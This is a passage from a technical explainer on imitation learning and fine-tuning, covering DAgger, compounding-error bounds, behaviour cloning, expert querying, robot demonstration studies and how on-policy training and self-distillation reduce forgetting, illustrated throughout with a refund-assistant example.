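The filters raised the score from 42.7% to 47.7%. About half of the increase came from the consistency checks and half from discarding questions that the model always answered as expected. The score peaked after seven rounds and then fell to 46.2%. The company would need human-labelled test questions to find that peak, and Sick and colleagues list knowing when to stop without labels as an open problem. Training on topics from three benchmarks at once also lowered the score on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test,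 by 4.9 points.

The 8.2-point gain on GSM8K came with reasoning switched on, so it needs another explanation. The model may have learned to use familiar methods more reliably, which would be valuable even if it learned no new facts. Sick and colleagues write that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge" and that consistent errors pass its checks.

This kind of training might help the refund company's assistant apply the 48-hour rule to groceries, but the new 24-hour window has to come from a prompt, a program or a person.

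### Questions to ask of a verifier after a shift

1. **Which version of the rule does it apply?** A program should name the rule and its date. For a reward model or judge model, the company needs to know when people made the judgements it learned from.
2. **How often does it now accept right and wrong answers?** Staff should decide a fresh sample that includes at least 30 wrong answers from the current assistant. Among 30 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 10% gives about 3 acceptances, and a rate of 40% gives about 12. If the assistant errs on 20% of claims, finding 30 wrong answers takes about 150 claims.
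3. **Do the rates differ between types of claim?** The overall rates can stay the same while the verifier fails on every claim between 24 and 48 hours.
4. **Has the overall acceptance rate changed?** A rise can come from a better assistant or a worse verifier, and only human decisions can show which.
5. **Does it share its mistakes with the generator?** This is likely if both learned from the same old decisions or come from the same base model.
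6. **What does it leave unchecked?** A program that checks the refund window won't notice a false promise in the same reply.
7. **Which right answers does it reject?** Staff should read a sample of the rejected answers, with extra examples of rare claims, because these answers never reach the training set.
8. **Do human ratings still rise with its score?** The company should compare them at several points during training, since a reward model that was reliable at the start can stop being reliable as the assistant changes.

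If the false acceptance rate for a type of claim is above the switching point, the company should stop using filtered answers for that type. It can repair the verifier, which may require changing only one number, or collect new demonstrations.

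## Collecting demonstrations in the situations a learner creates

When the refund company pays for new demonstrations, it must choose which situations they cover. Grocery claims are easy to cover because customers send them whatever the assistant does. It is harder to cover customers asking about the courier's call that the assistant promised in the first section's example, which never came. Staff never make that promise, so their recordings don't show how to answer these customers.

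More recordings can also fail to correct a bad habit. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from a human driver how to stop at a yellow light. A driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a moment later, so the car learns to predict its next action from its last one. This works very well on held-out recordings. On the road, the car brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking, because it now predicts its next action from that mistake. Further recordings contain the same correlation. A refund assistant could learn a similar habit, since staff rarely reverse themselves during a conversation, and it might then defend whatever it said first.

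### How errors compound

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert encounters, the learner chooses a different action from the expert at an average rate of $\epsilon$ per step. Ross and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with proving that the learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$.

The bound is easy to derive for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations. If its error rate there is $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, the chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on the learner may be in situations it has never seen, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left. With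 $J$ for the expected total cost,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes is

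$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

A simple process produces this formula. A system gives a series of yes-or-no answers, and each right answer depends on the one before. In training, the learner sees the correct previous answer and errs with probability $\epsilon$. In use, it sees its own previous answer. If that answer was wrong, the next one will be wrong too, unless a second slip happens to cancel the first. The chance of being wrong at step $t$ is therefore

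$$p_t = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p_{t-1}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the learner is wrong 1% of the time at the first step, 9% at the tenth and 43% at the hundredth. The table compares the expected number of mistakes with the number expected if earlier mistakes didn't make later ones more likely.

| Steps | Mistakes if errors are independent | Mistakes if errors feed on each other |
|---|---|---|
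| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 475 |

More ordinary demonstrations do help if they lower $\epsilon$. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of mistakes over 100 steps falls from 29 to about 5, which is still nearly 50 times the number expected with independent errors. A model that cannot represent the expert's behaviour will also stop improving at some error rate above zero, however many demonstrations it gets.

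### DAgger, line by line

DAgger collects answers in the situations that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
2. In round $i$, combine the expert and the current learner. At each step, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner acts otherwise. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version, the expert never acts again after that.
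3. Run this combination for several episodes and record every situation it reaches.
4. Have the expert say what they would do in each of these situations, and save that as the answer, even where the learner acted differently.
5. Add the new examples to those from all earlier rounds.
6. Train the next learner on the whole dataset.
7. After the last round, keep whichever learner does best on validation data.

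In the refund example, the assistant handles a set of conversations, and staff then write the reply they would have sent at each point. When the customer asks about the missing call, a staff member writes an apology and settles the claim. The assistant's own messages, including its promise, appear only as input, and the model is trained to imitate only the staff replies. The loop therefore doesn't train the model on its own answers, which is what causes model collapse.

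This procedure suits text better than driving, because staff can read conversations afterwards and take their time over each reply. A human driver has to give the correct steering angle in real time, while the learner is steering the car.

The fifth line needs care after a concept shift because DAgger keeps all its data. After the refund window shrinks, the pool still contains approvals made under the 48-hour rule. The company has to remove them, have staff decide those requests again under the new rule, or label each one with the old rule.

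#### The guarantee and the meaning of u

Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\epsilon$ on the situations that the *learner* reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the expert first does the whole task, then the learner does the first step and the expert does the rest, then the learner does the first two steps, and so on until the learner does all $T$. Each change adds one action by the learner, which differs from the expert's with probability $\epsilon$ on average and, when it does, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Together, the $T$ changes add at most $uT\epsilon$ on average.

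If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1. A learner with an error rate of 1% over 100 steps then makes one mistake on average, compared with 29 in the sequence example. But the learner can reach that rate only if it has some way to detect that its last answer was wrong. In the sequence example its only input is that answer, so no amount of correction would help.

When mistakes are hard to undo, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than $T^2\epsilon$. A false promise has a small $u$ if staff can correct it in two messages. A large refund paid to a fraudster may have a much larger $u$, because nobody can get the money back. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot where its original plan can no longer continue. For mistakes like these, the company should require staff approval before the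 assistant acts, whatever data it trains on.

The full DAgger theorem also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The error rate in its bound is that of the best single model for all the situations collected over the rounds, which can be higher than the error rate on the expert's own situations. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one with a single, clearly curved minimum. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, so the theorem gives reason to expect improvement for a language model but doesn't guarantee it.

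### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues' tests date from 2011 and used linear models, so they are mainly of historical interest. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated steering on a track that floats in space. The learner received a 25 × 19 pixel image and updated its steering five times a second. Training on more of the person's own laps did not improve its driving, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which collected about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

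In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained on expert data often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, and 3,030 when the expert kept control part of the time in early rounds, with its share halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's help freed Mario when he was stuck, which produced more varied data than hundreds of images of him in one place.

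The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a model reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue. Accuracy was 82% without that clue, 83.6% when the model trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. The model also had an image of each letter, so a wrong guess did little harm to the next one.

### Whether offline demonstrations can be enough

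In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenge the idea that interaction is necessary. They study behaviour cloning with *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's action. Summed over an episode, log loss measures how much probability the model gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. They can therefore bound how often entire episodes differ from the expert's, instead of counting errors at single steps and assuming the worst outcome after each one.

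Suppose the developer has $n$ demonstrated episodes and chooses from a finite set of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, including the expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most proportional to the following.

| Method | Extra cost | With $T = 100$ and $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, older analysis | $T^2\,\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | 100 |
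| Behaviour cloning with log loss | $T\,\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | 1 |
| DAgger | $uT\,\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $u$ |

So offline cloning can match interactive collection. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general without further assumptions about the set of policies. Their result is consistent with the $T^2\epsilon$ bound because that bound is stated for a given per-step error rate, while their analysis fixes the number of demonstrations and lets training reduce the error.

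The result requires that the set of policies contain the expert's and that the same policy apply at every step, so that what the model learns at one step also helps at the others. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the cost can again grow with $T^2$, unless the problem satisfies a further condition similar to a small $u$. Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that performance did not get worse with longer episodes. The demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning, not from people. They describe their results on text generation as more nuanced, and acknowledge that interactive collection probably has practical advantages that current theory doesn't explain well.

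The first condition is doubtful for the refund company. If staff call a restaurant before deciding and the record doesn't include the call, a model given only the record can't reproduce their decisions.

#### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the model can represent the expert and whether the expert's data cover the learner's situations.

In the *easy* regime, the model can represent the expert, so enough ordinary demonstrations will drive the error towards zero. This is close to Foster and colleagues' setting. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning performed very well on the common imitation learning benchmarks, which suggests that these benchmarks are a poor test of how methods handle compounding errors.

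In the *hard* regime, the model can't represent the expert, and the learner reaches situations that the expert never visits. The error can then grow with $T^2$, and only further answers from the expert can prevent it. The example of the missing phone call, which involves a promise that staff never make, is in this regime unless the model already learned a good reply in earlier training.

They call the regime between these *Goldilocks*. The model can't fully represent the expert, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, so no situation is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert. Behaviour cloning then falls short of the expert by at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. For a conversation of 20 steps with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $C = 5$ and $u = 1$, these bounds are 1 and 4, compared with 0.2 for interactive collection.

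Spencer and colleagues propose closing this gap with a simulator instead of more expert time. The developer runs the learner in the simulator to see which situations it reaches, then gives more weight to the recorded demonstrations of those situations. This is importance weighting, as in the grocery example, but the developer has to repeat it after each update because the learner's situations change. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a related reweighting when the recordings contain some of the expert's own situations too often, for example because cameras in different rooms record at different rates.

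Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime. The company can easily check its own case by searching the staff archive for conversations like the assistant's worst ones. Reweighting may be enough if staff have handled even a few of these, but it can't help if they have handled none.

### Continuous actions

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a learner can match an expert's choice exactly, but a robot arm that has to move 31.7 millimetres will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), by Simchowitz and colleagues, proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100.

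If the system may be unstable without control, as a balancing robot is, no method that learns only from a fixed set of expert demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. If the system is stable by itself, errors can still grow exponentially for a wide class of smooth policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Both results establish only that some system exists on which the method fails, so errors need not grow exponentially on every robot.

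*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics researchers already use. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before checking its state again. This can help because a learned policy's reactions can amplify an error, while a stable system left alone for a few steps reduces it. Zhang and colleagues prove that fairly short chunks keep the total error within a constant factor of the error on the expert's data, however long the task is. The robot has to execute the whole chunk, since predicting several actions and using only the first doesn't help. The system also has to be stable without feedback from the policy, which a low-level controller that tracks target positions can often ensure.

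The other remedy is to add small random disturbances to the commands that reach the robot while the expert demonstrates. This works in unstable systems too, provided that the expert can stabilise them and that the system and the expert's behaviour are smooth. The dataset records the expert's command without the disturbance, so every example shows a sensible response to being slightly off course. Disturbances grow most in the directions where the learner's own errors would grow most, so the demonstrations contain more recoveries in those directions. Some demonstrations have to be free of disturbances, because disturbed paths differ systematically from undisturbed ones, and a policy trained only on disturbed paths would inherit the difference.

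This method uses random noise instead of the learner to create the situations, so the developer can collect all the demonstrations in one session, before any policy exists. In simulated running tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the method, with enough noise, did about as well as more complicated interactive methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because poor early policies led it into unhelpful situations.

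The refund company could try something similar by inserting plausible mistakes into staged conversations and having staff repair them. The comparison is loose because a false promise is a large jump rather than a small disturbance. Staff would also have to guess which mistakes the assistant will make, whereas the assistant's own conversations show them.

### When to ask the expert

DAgger requires a human answer at every step, which soon becomes a lot of work. If the assistant handles 200 conversations per round and writes eight replies in each, staff have to write 1,600 replies, most of them for situations the assistant already handles well. Several later methods require human answers only at some steps. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) reviews the main ones.

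In *human-gated* collection, introduced for robots as HG-DAgger, a person watches the learner, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and returns control once it is safe again. This is more natural than DAgger's constant switching, which can make a robot oscillate and confuse the person steering it. But the person has to watch all the time and tends to keep control for long stretches, which shifts the data back towards situations the expert creates.

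Other methods let the system decide when to ask the expert. One method is to train several copies of the model, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and ask the expert when the copies disagree. If three of five copies approve a claim and two decline it, staff decide. This catches claims that the training data leave in doubt, but it doesn't catch concept shift, because all five copies learned the 48-hour rule and will approve a claim made after 30 hours.

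A system can also set thresholds for novelty and risk. *Novelty* is how far a situation is from those in the training data, and *risk* is the estimated chance that the task will fail from this point on. An unusual question about opening hours is novel but harmless, while a routine claim for 400 euros may be risky. ThriftyDAgger, one of the methods Wang and Kantor list, combines novelty and risk under a query budget.

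The number of requests staff can answer determines where the thresholds go. Suppose the assistant writes 5,000 replies a week and staff can answer 50 requests. The company can set the threshold at the score that only 1% of replies exceeded in a normal week. When groceries arrive, perhaps 8% exceed it, which produces 400 requests. If staff answer them in order of arrival, they will reach their limit on Monday and see none of the weekend's requests. Drawing 50 at random from the 400 avoids this. The sudden rise in requests is also a useful warning of a shift.

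Whichever rule it uses, the company should also send staff a small random sample of ordinary replies. This is the only way to find mistakes that the assistant makes confidently in familiar situations. Requests chosen by a threshold also overrepresent difficult cases, so the company can't use them to estimate the assistant's overall error rate.

### Recent evidence from robots

Wang and Kantor compared ways of collecting corrections for a simulated three-joint arm that must reach a target between obstacles. They trained a first policy on 500 demonstrations, then ran five rounds of human-gated collection. For reproducibility, they replaced the human with a planning program, which took over when the arm was about to collide or had stalled.

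Their own method adds artificial recoveries to the corrections without taking more of the expert's time. It measures how far the policy's predicted actions typically deviate from the recorded ones, shifts recorded positions by about that much, and uses a simple controller to calculate a smooth path back.

| Training data | Success after round 1 | Success after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations only | 68.0% | – |
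| With corrections | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| With corrections and calibrated noise | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| With corrections and the best fixed noise level | 83.9% | 89.2% |

The corrections account for most of the improvement. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the learner choosing the situations, because no policy received the same number of additional ordinary demonstrations. Averaged over the five rounds, calibrated noise added 2.8 points. The best fixed noise level fell as the policy improved, and large disturbances that helped in the first round hurt performance in the last two. A company that inserts mistakes into staged conversations should probably also make those mistakes subtler as its assistant gets better.

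Corrections alone didn't help on a harder task, where a simulated arm reaches for a lever inside a cluttered engine room. Success was 58.0% with demonstrations only, 57.4% after one round of corrections, and 58.1% after two. Most failures were collisions within the first second, so the interventions covered few of the situations that mattered. With calibrated noise, success was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two. These figures have standard errors of four to five points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

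The source of demonstrations can matter even when they all succeed. In *DATAFARM*, Sahoo, Huang and Silver (2026) fine-tuned a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a robot model that takes images and instructions and outputs movements. They used a real arm and three tabletop tasks, such as putting three toys on a plate without collisions. For each task and source, they trained on 20 successful demonstrations and ran 20 trials.

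| Source of the demonstrations | Successes in 60 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7% |
| Planning program | 5 | 8.3% |
| Planning program, adjusted to resemble human motion | 34 | 56.7% |
| Person controlling the arm remotely | 37 | 61.7% |

The unadjusted planner solved the tasks, but it moved in ways that were rare in the recordings the model was originally trained on. Sahoo and colleagues adjusted the planner's arm postures, style of movement and timing to resemble those recordings. Without the timing adjustment, the fine-tuned policy failed every trial.

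The adjusted planner and the person differ by three trials, far too few to show that either is better. The planner's data gave the better result on one task and the person's on the other two. Only one policy was trained per task and source, so chance differences between training runs could also affect the order. The large gap between the two planner versions is much more convincing. It shows that machine-made demonstrations can replace new human ones on these tasks, although the adjustment was modeled on recordings that people had produced. The planner also can't demonstrate tasks it can't solve, such as folding a cloth, so those demonstrations would have to come from people.

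The results also suggest checking style when demonstrations are text. If a contractor's replies are correct but written in a very different style from the assistant's, the assistant may learn less from them than from staff corrections that change only what is wrong.

### Corrections for language-model agents

The Keeta assistant from the first section is a language-model agent that acts over many steps, and its later training resembles DAgger. Jiang and colleagues corrected failures from the assistant's own conversations, and the failure rate fell over five rounds. But the expert was mostly an outside frontier model, and the assistant learned by self-distillation instead of imitating the corrected text directly.

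Their study is therefore evidence that corrections in the learner's own situations can work for text, but it doesn't show that people have to write them. A stronger model is a reasonable expert when it can read the current rule and everything else the decision depends on, but a poor one when only the staff know about the change. If the company has told its team about the 24-hour window in a meeting but hasn't updated the written procedure, a stronger model will correct the assistant towards the old rule, with well-written explanations. Then the company should have staff correct a sample of the same conversations and compare the two sets of answers before training on either.

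### Signs that corrections aren't working

The engine-room result shows what happens when the expert takes over after the decisive mistake. Suppose an assistant promises a customer a call in its third reply, the customer complains two messages later, and a member of staff takes over only then. The assistant can learn from the staff member's replies how to apologise, but not that its third reply was wrong. If the company also saves the earlier part of the conversation as a successful example, the assistant will learn to make the promise. Staff should mark the first reply they would have changed, then rewrite it and the replies that follow. A long average gap between that reply and the takeover suggests that the person watching is reacting too slowly or that the threshold triggers takeovers too late.

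Experts can be inconsistent. If 70% of staff would offer a voucher for a broken promise and 30% would not, even the best fixed answer disagrees with staff 30% of the time, and more labels won't reduce this. With continuous actions, the result can be worse than either expert's choice. In Wang and Kantor's example, one controller passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, so an average of the two drives straight into it. The company can have two people answer the same 50 situations separately before it pays for the rest. If they often disagree, it should settle on a rule first. Otherwise, the assistant's answer will depend on who labeled more examples.

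A learner can reach situations that the expert never would, and the expert's labels for them may be guesses. Staff have no practice, for example, in rescuing a conversation in which the assistant has made three contradictory promises. Early versions of a learner produce many such situations, and if later versions never produce them again, the labels use staff time and some of the model's capacity without improving anything. Signs of this include answers that take unusually long, low agreement between staff, and a growing share of labelled situations that the current assistant no longer reaches. The company can limit the problem by having staff act in part of the early conversations, as in the Mario experiment, and by ending a conversation once it is beyond repair. Staff should also be free to answer that a person has to take over, because that is often the right action to teach.

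## Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations without losing other abilities

Once staff have written the replies that the assistant couldn't, the company has to train the assistant on them. This can damage abilities that have little to do with the new replies. For example, an assistant that has just learned to settle grocery claims may follow formatting instructions less reliably. Researchers call this *forgetting*. It is hard to avoid because the most useful demonstrations contain something the model would not have written on its own, and training on improbable text changes a model the most.

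Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises $-\ln p$ for each token of a demonstration, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. A token with a probability of 90% adds 0.1 nats to the loss, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

Suppose a staff member writes a twelve-token reply declining a claim made after 30 hours. One token expresses the decision, and the assistant gives it a probability of 10% because it learned the old rule. The other eleven are wording, and the assistant gives each of them 30% because it would have phrased the reply differently. The decision then contributes 2.3 nats to the loss and the wording 13.2, so 85% of the loss comes from phrasing that the company may not care about. If the refusal were in the assistant's usual style, with each wording token at 90%, the decision would make up two thirds of the loss.

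### Evidence that on-policy training forgets less

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and measured its average change in accuracy on the other two tasks as well as a mathematics test and two safety tests. The SFT demonstrations came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rather than from humans, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

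They used GRPO for reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. The table shows the changes in percentage points, where a negative drop is a slight improvement.

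| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

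SFT improved instruction following more, but it always caused more forgetting. The learning rate explains part of this forgetting. Among models trained on their own initial answers, a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the models trained at that rate didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task as those trained at the higher rate, even with more passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues also tested which feature of reinforcement learning protects a model from forgetting. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot about as little. The researchers conclude that the protection comes mainly from on-policy data.

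However, the data have to stay on-policy. Models trained on correct answers they had written before training began still forgot a lot, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached its usual accuracy or better with little or no forgetting. For the refund company, this would be much simpler than adopting reinforcement learning.

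### Distance from the starting model

These results are surprising given the KL divergence each method minimises. SFT minimises the forward divergence between target and model, while reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimises the reverse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the forward divergence uses samples from the target, while the reverse uses samples from the model being trained. The reverse divergence lets a model drop parts of the target, so one might expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting than SFT.

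Chen and colleagues use a simulation to show that training with the reverse divergence can preserve earlier abilities better than training with the forward one. Their target distribution has two humps, one for the model's earlier abilities and one for the new task. If the model is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old hump to reach the new one. Once its overlap with the new hump has risen by 0.9, it has lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under the reverse divergence and 0.64 under the forward one. But if the model also has two humps, the reverse divergence shifts one onto the new task and leaves the other largely intact, while the forward divergence moves probability out of the old hump and loses 0.12 of the overlap. The researchers argue that language models are closer to the two-hump case, though one-dimensional curves can only illustrate this.

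Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that a single quantity predicts forgetting, whatever the training method. It is the divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)\right]$$

The refund company could estimate this without testing any old abilities, by having the starting model answer some refund claims and averaging $\ln\pi_0(y|x)-\ln\pi(y|x)$ over its answers $y$.

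The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. Their GRPO runs included no penalty for moving away from the starting model. At equal accuracy on the new task, GRPO left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, with the largest drops after training on mathematics.

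The researchers also built a toy task that took little enough computation for many full training runs. A small network first learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd from even handwritten digits. It could name any even digit for an even one, so many different answers were correct. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

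In the toy task, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So SFT does not have to cause much forgetting if the answers are close enough to what the model would already produce.

Suppose the assistant declines a 30-hour refund claim in 10% of its attempts, using many different wordings. Of the distributions that always decline, the closest to the starting model keeps those attempts in their existing proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the starting model is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$ nats. If staff always use one wording that the assistant would produce once in a million attempts, imitating them exactly would lead to the same decision but move the model $-\ln 10^{-6} = 13.8$ nats away, much further than necessary.

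Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-right policy closest to the starting policy. The proof measures closeness by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. This is the opposite direction from their best predictor of forgetting, but it predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy task, explaining 93% of the variation. In a chemistry experiment, an on-policy method that learned only from right answers behaved like GRPO, while an off-policy method that also used wrong answers behaved like SFT. This suggests that on-policy data, rather than learning from wrong answers, protects against forgetting.

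The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is weaker than the evidence that on-policy training leads to less forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal don't know why a larger divergence on a new task harms old abilities, or whether the link holds for the largest models.

A small divergence also isn't always desirable. After the refund window shrinks, the company wants the assistant to stop handling next-day claims the old way. The company should therefore measure divergence separately on claims whose right answer hasn't changed, where a large value may mean the assistant has lost an ability it should have kept.

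Behavior that a model almost never produces is also hard to teach with reinforcement learning. If the assistant declines 30-hour claims in only 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has less than an 8% chance of containing a correct refusal. In all other groups, every answer gets the same score, so they provide no training signal for GRPO. A demonstration would immediately give the model a correct refusal to learn from.

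### Self-distillation fine-tuning

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with on-policy training. Its method, *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT), uses one model as both student and teacher. The student's input contains only the task, while the teacher's also includes a demonstration of how to do it.

1. Take a situation $x$ and its demonstration $c$, such as a claim and the reply that staff wrote.
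2. Have the student write its own reply $y$ from the situation alone.
3. Give the teacher the situation and the demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way. The teacher doesn't write a reply. It calculates how probable each possible next token would be at every point in the student's reply.
4. Change the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's parameters a small fraction, between 1% and 5%, of the way towards the student's.

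The loss is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi(y|x,c)}\right]$$

The software makes this comparison token by token. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues note that the forward divergence worked better in practice at the token level, although their derivation uses the reverse divergence.

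Under this loss, the person supplies the content and the model supplies the wording. Suppose the student is about to state its decision on a 30-hour claim, with a probability of 90% for "approved" and 10% for "declined". The teacher has read the staff's refusal, so it gives these words 5% and 95%. The divergence at this token is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.601 − 0.225 = 2.376 nats.

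At the greeting, the student might choose "Hi" 60% of the time and the teacher 55%, with both choosing "Hello" otherwise. The divergence is only 0.005 nats, so almost all of the training signal goes to the decision. Much as in DAgger, the student also gets guidance on replies it began itself, which limits compounding errors.

The method works only if the teacher can use the demonstration. On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% of tasks right without demonstrations and 100% with them. A high score is expected when the demonstration contains the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's answers were also closer to the starting model's than those of a model after SFT (0.68 nats versus 1.26).

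#### Results

The table gives accuracy on the new task and the average score on six benchmarks of earlier abilities. That average was 65.5% before training.

| New task | Before | After SFT | After SDFT | Earlier abilities, SFT | Earlier abilities, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

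SDFT learned more and forgot less than SFT on all three tasks, though some individual losses were larger than the average. After chemistry training, accuracy at following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with SFT. The researchers tried to repair the SFT models by training them to match the original model on general prompts. This recovered part of the loss, but the repaired models still did worse than SDFT on both learning and forgetting.

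In another experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The researchers had GPT-5 write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles on these events. The teacher saw both the relevant article and the answer.

| Method | All details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
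| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

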